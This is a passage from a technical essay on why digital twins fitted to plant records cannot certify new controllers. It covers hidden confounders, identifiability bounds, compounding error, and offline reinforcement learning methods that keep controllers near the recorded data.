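A weaker form of the fault may be more common and harder to notice. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on a virtual vehicle's drives around an obstacle, leaving out every drive that ended in a collision. The data included many positions near the obstacle but little variety in steering there, because other steering would have caused a crash. Turning the wheel has the same effect everywhere in the virtual world, but the trained simulator underestimated that effect near the obstacle. Plant records similarly contain little variety in control moves near alarm limits.

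The model's wrong forecast for an unsafe turn also resembled the safe drives in its training data, so common methods for flagging unfamiliar situations often raised no alarm. Comparing several models did not reliably help either, because models that all underestimated the steering in the same way could agree more closely as the steering moved further from the data. This weakens the case for testing on a second twin fitted to the same records. Yu and colleagues worked with vehicles and robots, so their results support the mechanism but do not show how often it occurs in industrial plants.

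More training does not necessarily help. In *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026), longer training made the learned predictor worse at controlling a simulated population of neurons. The study tested whether this happened because the predictor's response to its control input did not follow the input's true strength.

### Causes that nobody recorded

The chiller data lacked variation in the control moves. A twin fitted to records with plenty of variation can also mispredict if an unrecorded factor influenced both the move and the result.

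*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fleet of cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes a car with old pads skid. Drivers who know their pads are old avoid braking hard, so hard braking always works in the data set, which does not include the age of the pads. A twin that copies this pattern will match the data and look more accurate than one that correctly includes the skids.

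*A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) lists the purity of a raw material and the temperature of the coolant or the surroundings as conditions that can affect many sensors without appearing in the data. Suppose half the deliveries to a batch reactor are pure and half are contaminated. Fast feeding gives a peak temperature of 90 °C with pure material and 120 °C with contaminated material. The operators can smell the difference and feed fast only when the material is pure, so every fast batch in the records peaks at 90 °C. If the safety limit is 110 °C, a controller that always feeds fast will pass a test on a twin fitted to these records, but on the plant it will breach the limit in half the batches.

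An automatic controller that uses only logged measurements cannot react to a smell, so its records largely avoid this problem. But it tends to make the same move in the same situation, as the chiller rules did. Human operators vary their moves more, often for reasons the historian does not record. An archive that mixes manual and automatic operation can therefore have both problems, in different periods.

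### Why records alone cannot certify a twin

Cornish and colleagues start from a strict definition of a good twin. They call a twin interventionally correct if, for essentially every starting state $x_0$ and every sequence of moves $a_{1:T}$,

$$\hat{X}_{1:T}(x_0, a_{1:T}) \;\overset{d}{=}\; X_{1:T}(a_{1:T}) \;\text{ given }\; X_0 = x_0$$

The left side is the readings that the twin produces over $T$ steps, and the right side is the readings that the real process would produce if someone made those moves. The sign between them means that the two have the same probability distribution. The twin has to produce each outcome as often as the real process would, but it doesn't have to forecast each run exactly. For example, a plan that would breach a limit in 2% of real runs has to do so in 2% of simulated ones.

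Let $A_{1:T}$ be the moves that the plant's operators or controller actually made. Their Theorem 3 shows that if $P(A_{1:T} \ne a_{1:T}) > 0$, meaning that these moves did not always match the plan $a_{1:T}$, then the distribution of the recorded data does not uniquely determine the distribution of outcomes under that plan without further assumptions. Even an infinite archive would provide only the distribution of the recorded data, so collecting more records of the same kind does not remove the problem.

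The proof uses an imaginary second plant that gives the same readings as the real one, both when the operators followed the plan and when they did something else. The plants differ only in what would have happened if the operators had followed the plan on the occasions when they didn't. For example, the real plant might have stayed at 90 °C, while the imaginary one might have reached 150 °C. Since nobody followed the plan on those occasions, the two plants leave identical records. A twin can't be correct for both plants, and nobody can calculate from the records which plant produced them.

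The theorem, a standard result in causal inference, rules out certifying a twin from records alone, but it gives no reason to think that most fitted twins are badly wrong. It applies even if the operators followed the plan in 99% of cases, which would leave little room for a large average error. The imaginary plant may also be physically absurd.

Papers on medical twins, which simulate patients under treatments they did not receive, reach similar conclusions. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) argues that predictive accuracy can show that a twin reproduces observed outcomes, but does not by itself make its simulations of unobserved outcomes credible. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) treats the simulated outcome as a substitute for the unobserved one, and its credibility depends on how well the simulator reproduces what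 can be observed. Both papers treat good fit as a minimum requirement, so a twin that cannot predict how the plant runs under the old controller deserves little trust for a new one.

Cornish and colleagues describe assumptions that would make certification possible in principle. If a random draw decides each move, as in a clinical trial, no hidden cause can have influenced the choice. Without randomisation, an engineer can assume that every move depended only on recorded information and unrelated chance. This assumption holds in a deterministic system, where the earlier readings and the moves fix the next readings exactly. They consider determinism a reasonable assumption for some low-level physics and engineering problems, but they expect hidden causes in most data from processes with random variation.

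None of these assumptions supplies moves that are missing from the records. In the tank example, the controller reacted only to the recorded level, so there was no unrecorded cause, but the valve's strength still could not be determined. An engineer who relies on one of the exceptions must also show that the records contain the relevant moves under the relevant conditions. Even experiments do not remove the need for assumptions. Dadgostari and Nazemi construct pairs of systems that give the same results in every experiment in a finite set but differ on the question of interest, so some knowledge of how the system is built has to come from outside the experiments.

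### Bounds that can prove a twin wrong

The records do limit how wrong a twin can be. In 1990 the econometrician Charles Manski worked out the limits by filling in every missing outcome with the worst possible value. Suppose that operators made a certain move in a fraction $p$ of the matching cases, that the average outcome in those cases was $\bar{y}$, and that the outcome always lies between $y_{\mathrm{lo}}$ and $y_{\mathrm{up}}$. If they had made the move in all the matching cases, the average would lie between

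$$p\,\bar{y} + (1-p)\,y_{\mathrm{lo}} \quad\text{and}\quad p\,\bar{y} + (1-p)\,y_{\mathrm{up}}$$

The width of this interval, as a share of the whole range, is $1 - p$. Suppose the peak temperature in the batch reactor always lies between 80 and 120 °C. The operators fed fast in half the batches, so $p = 0.5$, and those batches had an average peak of 90 °C. The average peak if every batch were fed fast must then lie between 85 and 105 °C. The true value is 105 °C, the upper bound, because contaminated material peaks at 120 °C when fed fast.

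The bounds are much wider for a rarer move. If operators had fed fast in only 3% of matching batches, the bounds would run from 80.3 to 119.1 °C and leave 97% of the range open. For a move that nobody made, they leave the whole range open. Even on a coarse grid, the chiller plant had roughly ten million combinations of control values before the team applied its limits, and a fixed set of rules would have used very few of them. Long plans cause the same problem. If the old controller had a 90% chance of matching a plan at each step, independently of the other steps, it would match an entire ten-step plan only 35% of the time.

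Cornish and colleagues made the bounds more useful for such sequences by sorting cases by later readings, up to the point where the recorded moves depart from the plan. Manski's original bounds sort cases only by their starting state. If a plan is common among runs that developed in a certain way, the new bounds for those runs can be fairly narrow. Cornish and colleagues also proved that nobody can tighten these bounds without adding assumptions.

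A twin whose predicted average falls outside the bounds is wrong, whatever the hidden causes. Engineers can therefore use the bounds to reject a twin, but never to certify one. In the batch reactor, where the bounds on the average peak under constant fast feeding are 85 and 105 °C, a twin that forecasts 110 °C would fail. The dangerous twin would pass, because its forecast of 90 °C is within the bounds.

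With real data, both the bounds and the twin's average are estimates, so the test rejects the twin only when their confidence intervals do not overlap. Cornish and colleagues tried it on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using hospital records of 11,677 patients with sepsis. They looked at the first four hours of intensive care, with 25 possible combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs in each hour. They set aside 5% of the patients to choose what to test, then tested 1,442 hypotheses about 14 physiological quantities. The simulator failed at least one test for ten of the quantities. For chloride in the blood, 24 of 94 hypotheses failed, compared with one of 46 under Manski's original bounds. In the failed tests, Pulse's chloride values were consistently too low and its sodium values too high.

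A plain comparison with the records would have misled the researchers. They show simulated and recorded bicarbonate levels for two treatment sequences. The simulator matched the records more closely for the sequence on which the test rejected it.

On an industrial plant, the method would need many independent runs. A batch plant has these, but a continuous plant has one long record, which engineers would have to cut into episodes far enough apart to treat as independent. The method would also probably reject fitted twins less often than it rejected Pulse, because fitting pulls a twin towards the recorded averages, which always lie inside the bounds.

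### Errors over long simulated runs

A controller test runs for many steps, and the twin builds each forecast on its own previous one. Suppose that every single step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and that the twin's dynamics multiply an existing error by at most $L$ per step. After $H$ steps the total error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

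The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives essentially this growth rate and calls the effect the compounding-error problem. With $L = 1.05$, the limit after 100 steps is about 2,600 times the one-step error. With $L = 0.9$, the tank's value when the valve follows a fixed plan, the limit never exceeds ten times the one-step error, however long the run. The difference comes from the process. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) compared the effects of the system, the data and the model, and found that the system's dynamics most strongly influenced the size and shape of the error.

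The formula needs an accurate value of $\epsilon$, but engineers can measure $\epsilon$ only for moves that the records contain. Feedback makes the problem worse because a new controller reacts to the twin's forecasts, so an early error changes its next moves and may take the run further from the recorded conditions. *Beyond Constant Parameters* (2025) lists this drift from the training data among the main limitations of its prediction model.

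*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* shows that compounding error can be kept modest. Its simulator, CCSS-RS, was fitted to the first 70% of a two-year record from the Avedøre treatment plant near Copenhagen and tested on the rest. In 10,000 test runs, it forecast five quantities over 1,000 steps, or about 33 hours, without receiving new measurements of them. The overall root-mean-square error was 0.696. For ammonium it was 0.82, which the paper equates with roughly 0.8 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, on a normal range of 0.1 to 12. In a separate set of 5,000 runs, the error grew by 33% between step 100 and step 1,000, compared with 65% for a simpler version of the simulator.

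In all these runs, the simulator received the plant's actual control moves, inflow, airflow and temperature. The scores therefore measure how well the simulator forecasts the plant under its usual control.

The developers also used the simulator to predict what would have happened in two test periods if the dissolved oxygen setpoint had been 0.2 milligrams per litre higher or lower. In the first period, raising the setpoint increased the predicted ammonium by 1.38 after 300 steps, and lowering it reduced the ammonium by 1.07. The predictions moved in the same directions in the second period, with an increase of 0.53 and a reduction of 1.73. This is surprising because bacteria need oxygen to turn ammonium into nitrate, so more oxygen should normally leave less ammonium.

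The developers point out that the plant alternates between phases with and without aeration, which can change the balance between the biological processes and may explain the result. They warn against treating the result as a general rule. A correlation in the records could also have reversed the sign, as happened with the distillation column's reflux. The plant regulates its treatment partly by the ammonium level, so high oxygen setpoints may have coincided with high ammonium. The set-up of the runs may also have contributed. The developers class blower airflow as an outside influence and held it at its recorded values, whereas on the plant a higher oxygen setpoint would normally increase the airflow.

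The records cannot show which explanation is right, because the plant followed only one plan during each test period and no readings exist for the others. The developers chose the two periods partly because the simulator forecast the results of the actual plan well there, but that accuracy is not evidence about the other plans. They describe the simulated responses as "learned associations, not causal guarantees", and recommend using the simulator to screen plans that an operator then reviews.

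Screening still depends on the direction of these responses. When the developers ranked eight plans for another test period, a plan with a smoothed oxygen setpoint came first, and the plan that raised the setpoint by 0.1 throughout came last. If the simulator has the sign wrong, operators could reject plans that deserve a trial. CCSS-RS gives the control moves a separate path into the forecast, and its predictions change considerably when the setpoint does, so it does not share the fault of the early chiller models. The sensitivity tests from the chiller project would help check the direction of the change, provided the engineers could agree on what to expect in each phase.

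Researchers can check such answers if they can run the new controller on the system that the twin copies. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Forecasting to Feedback* for a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, using a physics-based simulator in place of the real machine. They generated four data sets with the simulator, from narrow to broad, and fitted neural-network twins to each. For the narrowest set, increasing the data from 500 runs to 5,000 cut the forecast error under similar conditions from 0.345 to 0.135, but raised it under other conditions from 0.960 to 1.060. A test on held-out data from the narrow set would have shown only the improvement.

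Shi and colleagues then trained a controller in each of the four twins fitted to the most data and ran it on the physics-based simulator under six conditions. The twin fitted to the narrowest data had the highest average forecast error, 0.829, and its controller completed the fewest runs, four of six. The other three controllers each completed five, but forecast error poorly predicted how long each lasted in its worst run. The controller from the most accurate twin, with an error of 0.381, got 43% of the way through its worst run, while the controller from a twin with an error of 0.708 got 94% of the way through. Some of this may be chance, since each twin had only one controller.

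The researchers began the study after an experiment on a real plasma. A fitted model had closely followed a run of 1,314 steps, and a learned controller had stayed within tolerance in that model. In the experiment, however, the plasma began to drift after the switch from the PID controller to the learned one, 1.6 seconds into the discharge.

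## How training steers a controller towards the twin's errors

The plasma controller that drifted on the real machine may have run into an error in its model by chance. Training makes this more likely than chance alone would, because it compares a huge number of control moves and keeps those that score highest on the twin. A move can score well either because it works or because the twin's errors inflate its score.

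### The best of 100 settings

Suppose an engineer wants the best of 100 settings for a mill, and all 100 are equally good. The twin's score for each setting contains an error drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of one unit, say 1% of the energy bill. The twin has no overall bias, because its errors tend to cancel out over the 100 settings. But the engineer picks the setting with the highest score, and the largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 units on average. The chosen setting therefore looks about 2.5 units better than it is.

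Searching more settings increases the exaggeration, but slowly. The best setting looks too good by 1.5 units in a search of 10 settings, 3.2 units in a search of 1,000, and 3.9 units in a search of 10,000, the number of combinations on the Hangzhou mill's grid. These figures assume that errors at different settings are independent. In a real twin, neighbouring settings have similar errors, so 10,000 settings offer fewer independent chances of a favourable error.

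Searching on an imperfect twin can still find a better setting. If the true quality of the settings also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the setting that scores best on the twin looks about 3.5 units better than the average setting, and half of that improvement is real.

The search also favours settings outside coverage, where the twin's errors vary more. Suppose that 90 of the 100 equally good settings lie within coverage, where the twin's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and ten lie outside it, where the standard deviation is 1. One of those ten then gets the highest score about 97% of the time. A new controller is therefore more likely to take the plant outside coverage, as step 3 of the argument supposes it may, than it would be by chance. This effect disappears if the twin's scores for settings outside coverage are systematically too low.

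The engineer might then check the chosen setting on a second twin. If the two twins' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second twin reproduces on average 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 units of the illusory gain, and it scores the setting below its true value in fewer than one in 500 such searches. If the errors are independent, the second twin reproduces none of the gain on average and scores the setting below its true value half the time. The engineer would then see most of the predicted improvement disappear, which would be a reason to doubt the first twin.

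### What the example implies for the three arrangements

Arrangement A uses the same twin for training and testing, so the correlation is 1. The test reproduces the full 2.5 units, and repeating it with new random disturbances makes this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

In arrangement C, the correlation between the two twins' errors can take any value and can differ between controllers. In the tank example, testing on the reversed-valve twin exposed the controller with a gain of 5.8, which had scored well on the weak-valve twin, but the controller with a gain of −1.25 passed when tested on the weak-valve twin. Building the second twin differently may lower the correlation where the errors come from the choice of model, but it does little where they come from the records. For example, any model that closely follows the batch reactor's records will forecast a safe temperature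 for fast feeding.

Arrangement B works similarly, except that the errors start with the agent. An agent trained directly on the records chooses the moves it estimates to be most valuable, including some that it overrates. A twin fitted to the same batches would share the agent's mistake about fast feeding. But the two networks guess separately about untried moves, so their errors there may have less in common, and the twin could catch some of the agent's.

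Engineers can lose part of this advantage if they train 20 versions of the controller and keep the one that scores best on the twin, because they are again selecting for the twin's errors. If the versions were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent and normally distributed, the winner would look better than it is by an average of about 1.9 standard deviations of the error. The same happens more gradually when a team adjusts a failed controller and retests it until it passes.

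### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, relates a twin's errors to the score it gives a controller. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, a paper on training controllers from recorded data, give a form of it. For a plant without noise, it becomes

$$J(\pi,\hat f)-J(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat f}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t+1}\Big[V\big(\hat f(s_t,a_t)\big)-V\big(f(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

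The left side is the amount by which the twin overestimates the performance of the controller $\pi$. On the right, $V(s)$ is the total reward the controller would collect on the real plant starting from state $s$. Each bracket compares the value $V$ of the next state on the twin with that of the next state on the plant.

The proof uses runs in which the controller operates on the twin for the first $t$ steps and on the plant from then on. Increasing $t$ by one changes the expected total by exactly one term of the sum. Increasing $t$ from zero to the length of the run turns a run entirely on the plant into one entirely on the twin, so the terms add up to the difference between their expected totals.

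For a plant with noise, the lemma leads to a bound. If no single reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, then

$$\big|J(\pi,\hat f)-J(\pi,f)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\bar\epsilon(\pi)$$

Here $\bar\epsilon(\pi)$ is the average distance between the twin's and the plant's probabilities for the next state, on a scale from 0 to 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the factor multiplying it is 9,900, so an average distance of 0.01 would allow a gap of 99. Since the total reward cannot exceed 100, the bound is of little use as a numerical guarantee.

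The term $\bar\epsilon(\pi)$ averages the twin's error over the states and moves that the *new* controller visits on the twin, weighted by how often it visits them. A held-out test instead averages the error over the states and moves recorded under the old controller, so the two results can be very different. On the tank, the weak-valve twin has no error on the old controller's moves, apart from noise. For the controller with a gain of 5.8, the twin's forecast is wrong by 2 centimetres for every centimetre that the level is off.

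Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of error when comparing an old controller with a new one:

$$\text{real gain} \;\ge\; \text{gain on the model} - \text{error for the new controller} - \text{error for the old controller}$$

Suppose the twin predicts that the new controller will outperform the old one by 12 units, and its estimate for the old controller is off by 1 unit. The new controller is sure to be an improvement only if the twin's estimate for it is off by less than 11 units. Engineers can estimate the error for the old controller from the records, but the error for the new one depends on how well the twin generalises.

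Fröhlich and colleagues found a way to remove most of the error for the old controller. They start from a recorded run and use the model only to forecast how the outcome would change under a different move. This helps when small errors build up over a long run, but it cannot correct a wrong response to the control move. In the tank example, the level started 10 centimetres too high, and the old controller brought it down to 5 centimetres too high by closing the valve by 8 points. The new controller, with a gain of 5.8, would have closed it by 58 points. The weak-valve twin forecasts that the extra 50 points lower the level by 5 centimetres, so the corrected forecast puts the level on its setpoint. On the plant, the extra 50 points lower the level by 25 centimetres, which leaves it 20 centimetres too low.

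### Keeping the controller near the data

Engineers do not have to let training search everywhere the twin can produce a forecast. In pessimistic training, they deliberately lower the scores of moves for which the model may be unreliable. Yu, Thomas and colleagues replace the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that if $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a controller's penalised score on the model cannot exceed its performance on the real system. A good penalised score would then be trustworthy even outside coverage.

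Such a $u$ is hard to find. Cornish and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that records alone do not determine the outcome of a plan that operators did not always follow, so a small $u$ for such a plan needs further assumptions. In practice, Yu, Thomas and colleagues used the largest standard deviation predicted by any of several networks for $u$, and they acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees".

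The penalty worked well in some of their tests. One data set came from an agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run forward, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded run scored 2,312 on the new task. A controller trained on the learned model without the penalty scored 14, while one trained with it scored 2,531. This is good evidence that pessimism can prevent a controller from exploiting model errors and still let it improve on the data.

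But those data contained the agent's entire learning history, from its clumsy first attempts onwards. Plant records are more like another of the paper's data sets, which came from a single, partly trained controller. On a walking task with such data, the method scored 18, while a method that keeps the controller close to the recorded behaviour scored 81. Yu, Thomas and colleagues suspect that the moves in the data varied too little for the model to generalise.

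Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, put a hard boundary around the known region instead of a gradual penalty. A controller's score in their pessimistic model is approximately a lower limit on its real performance. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar boundary. A simulated run that crosses it ends, and the agent receives zero reward from then on, whereas MOReL often adds a large penalty. The difference would matter on a plant where every reward is negative, such as minus the energy used. The agent would then learn to leave the known region as soon as it could, because zero reward would be better than continuing.

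Later work has kept the basic idea. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies an uncertainty penalty to a learned model for training real robots. The method in Zhang, Huang and Zhang's *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs no model of the system. It trains two networks to estimate the value of each move, and favours moves with a high average estimate and a small difference between the two. An agent for arrangement B could use this method.

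Pessimism weakens step 3 of the argument, because a controller that stays within coverage rarely meets the twin's worst errors. It also limits what the controller can achieve. If a plant's operators have always been cautious, its best settings may lie outside the records, and a strict penalty would keep the controller away from them. A weaker penalty steers the controller away from the model's errors only if $u$ is large where the model is wrong.

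### Why an ensemble can be wrong together

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, engineers usually estimate $u$ by ensemble disagreement. They train several networks on the same records, starting each from different random weights. The networks' forecasts should agree closely where the records contain plenty of data, but may diverge elsewhere. The size of the spread serves as a warning.

The spread of the networks' forecasts measures only the part of the error that differs between networks. Suppose each network's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two networks' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The shared part of the error then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$, and the individual part $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. The forecasts scatter by about 0.45 around their average, while that average is typically wrong by about 0.89. Training a hundred more networks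 would give a more precise estimate of the scatter but would not reduce the shared error.

On the tank, agreement between the models can be almost meaningless. If an engineer fits $a$ and $b$ by gradient descent, which reduces the error on the records step by step, training changes only the combination that the records determine, $a - 0.8b$. Each model's value of $0.8a + b$ stays where its random starting values put it. If those starting values have mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the fitted valve strengths will have mean −0.244 and standard deviation about 0.08. The true strength, 0.5, is more than nine standard deviations from that mean. Nearly every model in the ensemble would forecast that opening the inlet valve lowers the level, and their close agreement would come from the choice of starting values.

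*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studies ensembles of networks that estimate the value of moves instead of forecasting the next state. Many methods train all the networks towards one shared, deliberately pessimistic target. The paper shows mathematically that this can make the estimates optimistic instead. In a small test problem built for the purpose, the estimates became optimistic for at least one state and move in 221 of 1,000 simulations.

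To fix this, Ghasemipour and colleagues gave each network its own target, which produced much better controllers on difficult maze tasks. But the networks still learned from the same data, so they were less independent than a plant test requires. The researchers observe that an ensemble cannot make accurate predictions about poor moves if the data contain none, and they add a penalty for such cases. Increasing the ensemble from four networks to 64 helped on the harder mazes, where the data were varied, but made no noticeable difference on tasks with a narrow range of recorded behaviour, which is more common in a plant.

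In *Beyond Penalization* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested an ensemble of forecasting models on a task simple enough to check everywhere. An agent moves along a line from −10 to 10 and tries to reach 0, and the data contain nearly optimal steps with some random variation. Even so, the ensemble often classed unfamiliar moves as familiar. Wang and colleagues had more success with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from recorded moves. They add noise to a proposed move and measure how well the network restores it. Poor restoration suggests the move is unlike those in the data.

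This gives a better measure of familiarity, but an unfamiliar move can be good or bad. To avoid penalising the good ones, Wang and colleagues use a learned forecasting model to predict where each unfamiliar move would lead, and reward the move if the predicted state is familiar and has a higher value. On one simulated running task, their full method scored 63.0, compared with 58.8 for a uniform penalty. They list reliance on the forecasting model among the method's limitations. On a plant, that model would be trained on the same records as the twin, and in the batch reactor it would forecast a familiar 90 °C if the controller fed contaminated material fast.

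### A screening test for wastewater plans

Familiarity was also an unreliable guide in a study of wastewater treatment plans. In *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) built a successor to the CCSS-RS simulator and added two checks on its approvals. In this study, the twin approves a plan if the forecast peak in nitrous oxide stays below a limit. Nitrous oxide is a strong greenhouse gas that treatment plants can release when they aerate too little.

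The first check is a support score, which measures how far the plan departs from recorded operation. The software searches 64 stretches of past operation for the ten whose conditions most resemble the present ones. It then calculates two average distances, one between the present conditions and the conditions in those ten, and one between the proposed control moves and the moves made in those ten. The score weights the first distance at 0.35 and the second at 0.65. A plan passes if its score is no higher than 90% of the scores from past operation.

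The second check tests whether the twin is consistent with itself. The software forecasts the plan as a whole, then divides it into shorter segments and joins their forecasts. It makes the cuts where the controls or outside influences change most abruptly, because an operator would recognise those moments. A perfectly consistent simulator would give the same forecast however the software divided the plan. If the full forecast stays below the limit but a divided one exceeds it, the software withdraws approval and reports which cut caused the disagreement.

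In one case, a plan with low oxygen passed the support check, and the twin forecast a peak of 0.0426, below the limit of 0.0465. The largest change in the plan was to the aeration setpoint, at step 6 of 16. When the software split the forecast at that step, the peak rose to 0.0549 and the plan failed. The reference value was 0.0599, so the original approval was wrong.

Simethy and colleagues took the reference value from Benchmark Simulation Model No. 2 (BSM2), which simulates the biological and chemical processes of a whole treatment plant. With BSM2 they could find out what each plan would have done, which a real plant's records cannot show. But BSM2 is itself a model, so the results measure how well the checks detect disagreement with BSM2, and a real plant might behave differently. The study also used records from two Danish plants, but only to replay past operation and compare the decisions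 with what had happened.

In the main test, over 16 steps, the twin approved 840 low-oxygen plans, but 187 of them exceeded the limit in BSM2. The table shows how many of these false-safe approvals each method of dividing the forecasts caught.

| Where the software divides the forecast | False-safe approvals caught, of 187 | Safe plans blocked, of 653 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| Once, in the middle | 20 | 9 |
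| At random points | 19 | 6 |
| At the largest changes | 93 | 16 |
| Wherever a search finds the most damaging cuts | 130 | 20 |

The check rejected 93 unsafe plans along with 16 safe ones, which is useful, especially since it needs no new plant data. The result also shows that a learned twin can contain evidence of its own mistakes. However, 94 of the 731 plans that remained approved were unsafe, or about one in eight, compared with between one in five and one in four before the check.

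Some of the 94 plans probably went undetected because the cuts were in the wrong places, since the search for damaging cuts caught 37 more but still missed 57. For those 57, the twin's forecast stayed below the limit wherever the search cut it. The twin was wrong but consistent, and a self-consistency check cannot detect that kind of error. If a fitted twin has learned from the records that a dangerous move is safe, its full and divided forecasts may agree perfectly.

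Performance also depended strongly on the length of the plan. For 24-step plans, the cuts at the largest changes caught none of the 194 false-safe approvals, and the search caught 48.

The study also tested a separate set of 27 low-oxygen plans, of which 17 exceeded the limit in BSM2. The twin approved 15 of those 17. The safe plans saved a median of 2.41% of the aeration energy, while the unsafe ones saved up to 7.02%. Training a controller on this twin to save energy would therefore strongly favour the plans that the twin wrongly approved. The support score would not necessarily prevent this. In each of three small groups of plans, the most familiar plan was unsafe, although three cases are too few to estimate a rate.

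Adding the self-consistency check to training would make passing it a new target for the search. Simethy and colleagues warn that someone could evade the check by avoiding large changes at the decisive moments. A controller could learn to do the same without intending to, because gradual moves would pass more often and score higher.

### Learned models that ranked controllers well

The best evidence in favour of testing on learned models comes from Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. They fitted models to recorded data from nine simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, swimming and running. They ran a varied set of controllers on each model and compared the scores with those from the original simulator, which stood in for the real system.

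Their main model forecasts the parts of the next state one at a time, basing each forecast partly on the earlier ones. For example, its forecast for a joint angle can depend on its forecast for the neighbouring joint. The standard alternative forecasts all the parts at once and treats their random variations as unrelated.

The researchers scored how well each method ordered the controllers by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. The table gives the results for five tasks. The last column is for a strong rival method that estimates a controller's value directly from the data, without forecasting states.

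| Task | One-after-another model | All-at-once model | Direct value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Cheetah running | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Finger turning an object | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Fish swimming | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Humanoid running | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

Across all nine tasks, the one-after-another model had the best median result for both ranking the controllers and estimating their actual scores. It did worse than the direct method on the finger task and had a negative rank correlation on one task, in which a robot arm inserts a ball.

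Zhang and colleagues also found that the models with the lowest error on held-out data generally gave more accurate evaluations of controllers. Held-out error was less informative among models with higher errors. This qualifies the finding from the tokamak study, where forecast error poorly predicted how long a controller would last. A very good fit to broad data may be more useful than the examples with narrow records suggest.

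How far this carries over to a plant depends on how much variety the plant's data contain. The data sets ranged from 40,000 recorded steps for pole balancing to 3 million for the humanoid, but the number of steps does not show how varied the moves were. The high correlations suggest that the data were varied enough to separate good controllers from bad ones on most of the tasks. Engineers cannot assume that data from a plant that has run for years under one controller are varied enough to do this.

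The choice of controllers probably helped as well. One of the four methods that produced them imitates the recorded moves, and some of the others favour moves similar to those in the data. None of the controllers had trained on the models later used to evaluate them, so they could not have learned to exploit those models' errors. The study therefore supports arrangement B, given broad data, much more than arrangement A.

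Ranking controllers is also easier than approving one. A model can rank 50 controllers almost correctly by average reward and still miss the one situation where the best of them breaches a limit.

### When the twin raises no alarm

These results show that a twin fitted to the same records can sometimes reveal a controller's errors in situations the records don't cover, so the argument does not hold in its strongest form. The twin's errors may differ from the controller's, or its forecasts may contradict one another. If a controller fails on the twin in an unfamiliar situation, engineers should take the failure seriously. It may be a false alarm, but it gives them a specific plan and forecast to investigate.

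The meaning of a pass in an unfamiliar situation, however, depends on how often the twin would have raised an alarm if the controller had been unsafe. Simethy and colleagues could count the 94 missed plans only because BSM2 supplied the true outcomes. An engineer with only plant records cannot make this count for untried moves, and a detection rate from one kind of test may not apply to another. In their tests, detection fell from 93 of 187 to none of 194. Without outside information about the detection rate, the absence of an alarm outside coverage is not evidence that the controller is safe.

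## Building the twin on physical and chemical laws

Physical laws apply to control moves that nobody has tried, so they can supply information that the plant records lack. As a simple example, suppose that in the tank with the undetermined valve, each extra point of valve opening lets in 10 litres a minute, and the tank has a cross-section of 2 square metres. Ten litres raise the level by 0.5 centimetres, which gives $b = 0.5$ without any data from the control loop. The records give $a - 0.8b = 0.5$, so $a = 0.9$.

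An engineer who knew only that $b$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 could have rejected the dangerous controller. Over that range, a gain of 5.8 multiplies a deviation by between −1.5 and −2.5 each minute, so the controller fails on every twin in the range. BCOOLER's engineers used similar knowledge when they compared their chiller models with expected responses, which a first-principles model has built in.

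### A heat exchanger outside its recorded range

In a simple heat exchanger, hot water on one side of a metal wall warms cold water on the other. Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, model an exchanger with two equations that treat each fluid as well mixed. Once the temperatures have settled, the heat that the hot water gives up equals the heat that crosses the wall and the heat that the cold water takes in:

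$$C_h(T_{h,\mathrm{in}}-T_{h,\mathrm{out}}) = UA\,(T_{h,\mathrm{out}}-T_{c,\mathrm{out}}) = C_c(T_{c,\mathrm{out}}-T_{c,\mathrm{in}})$$

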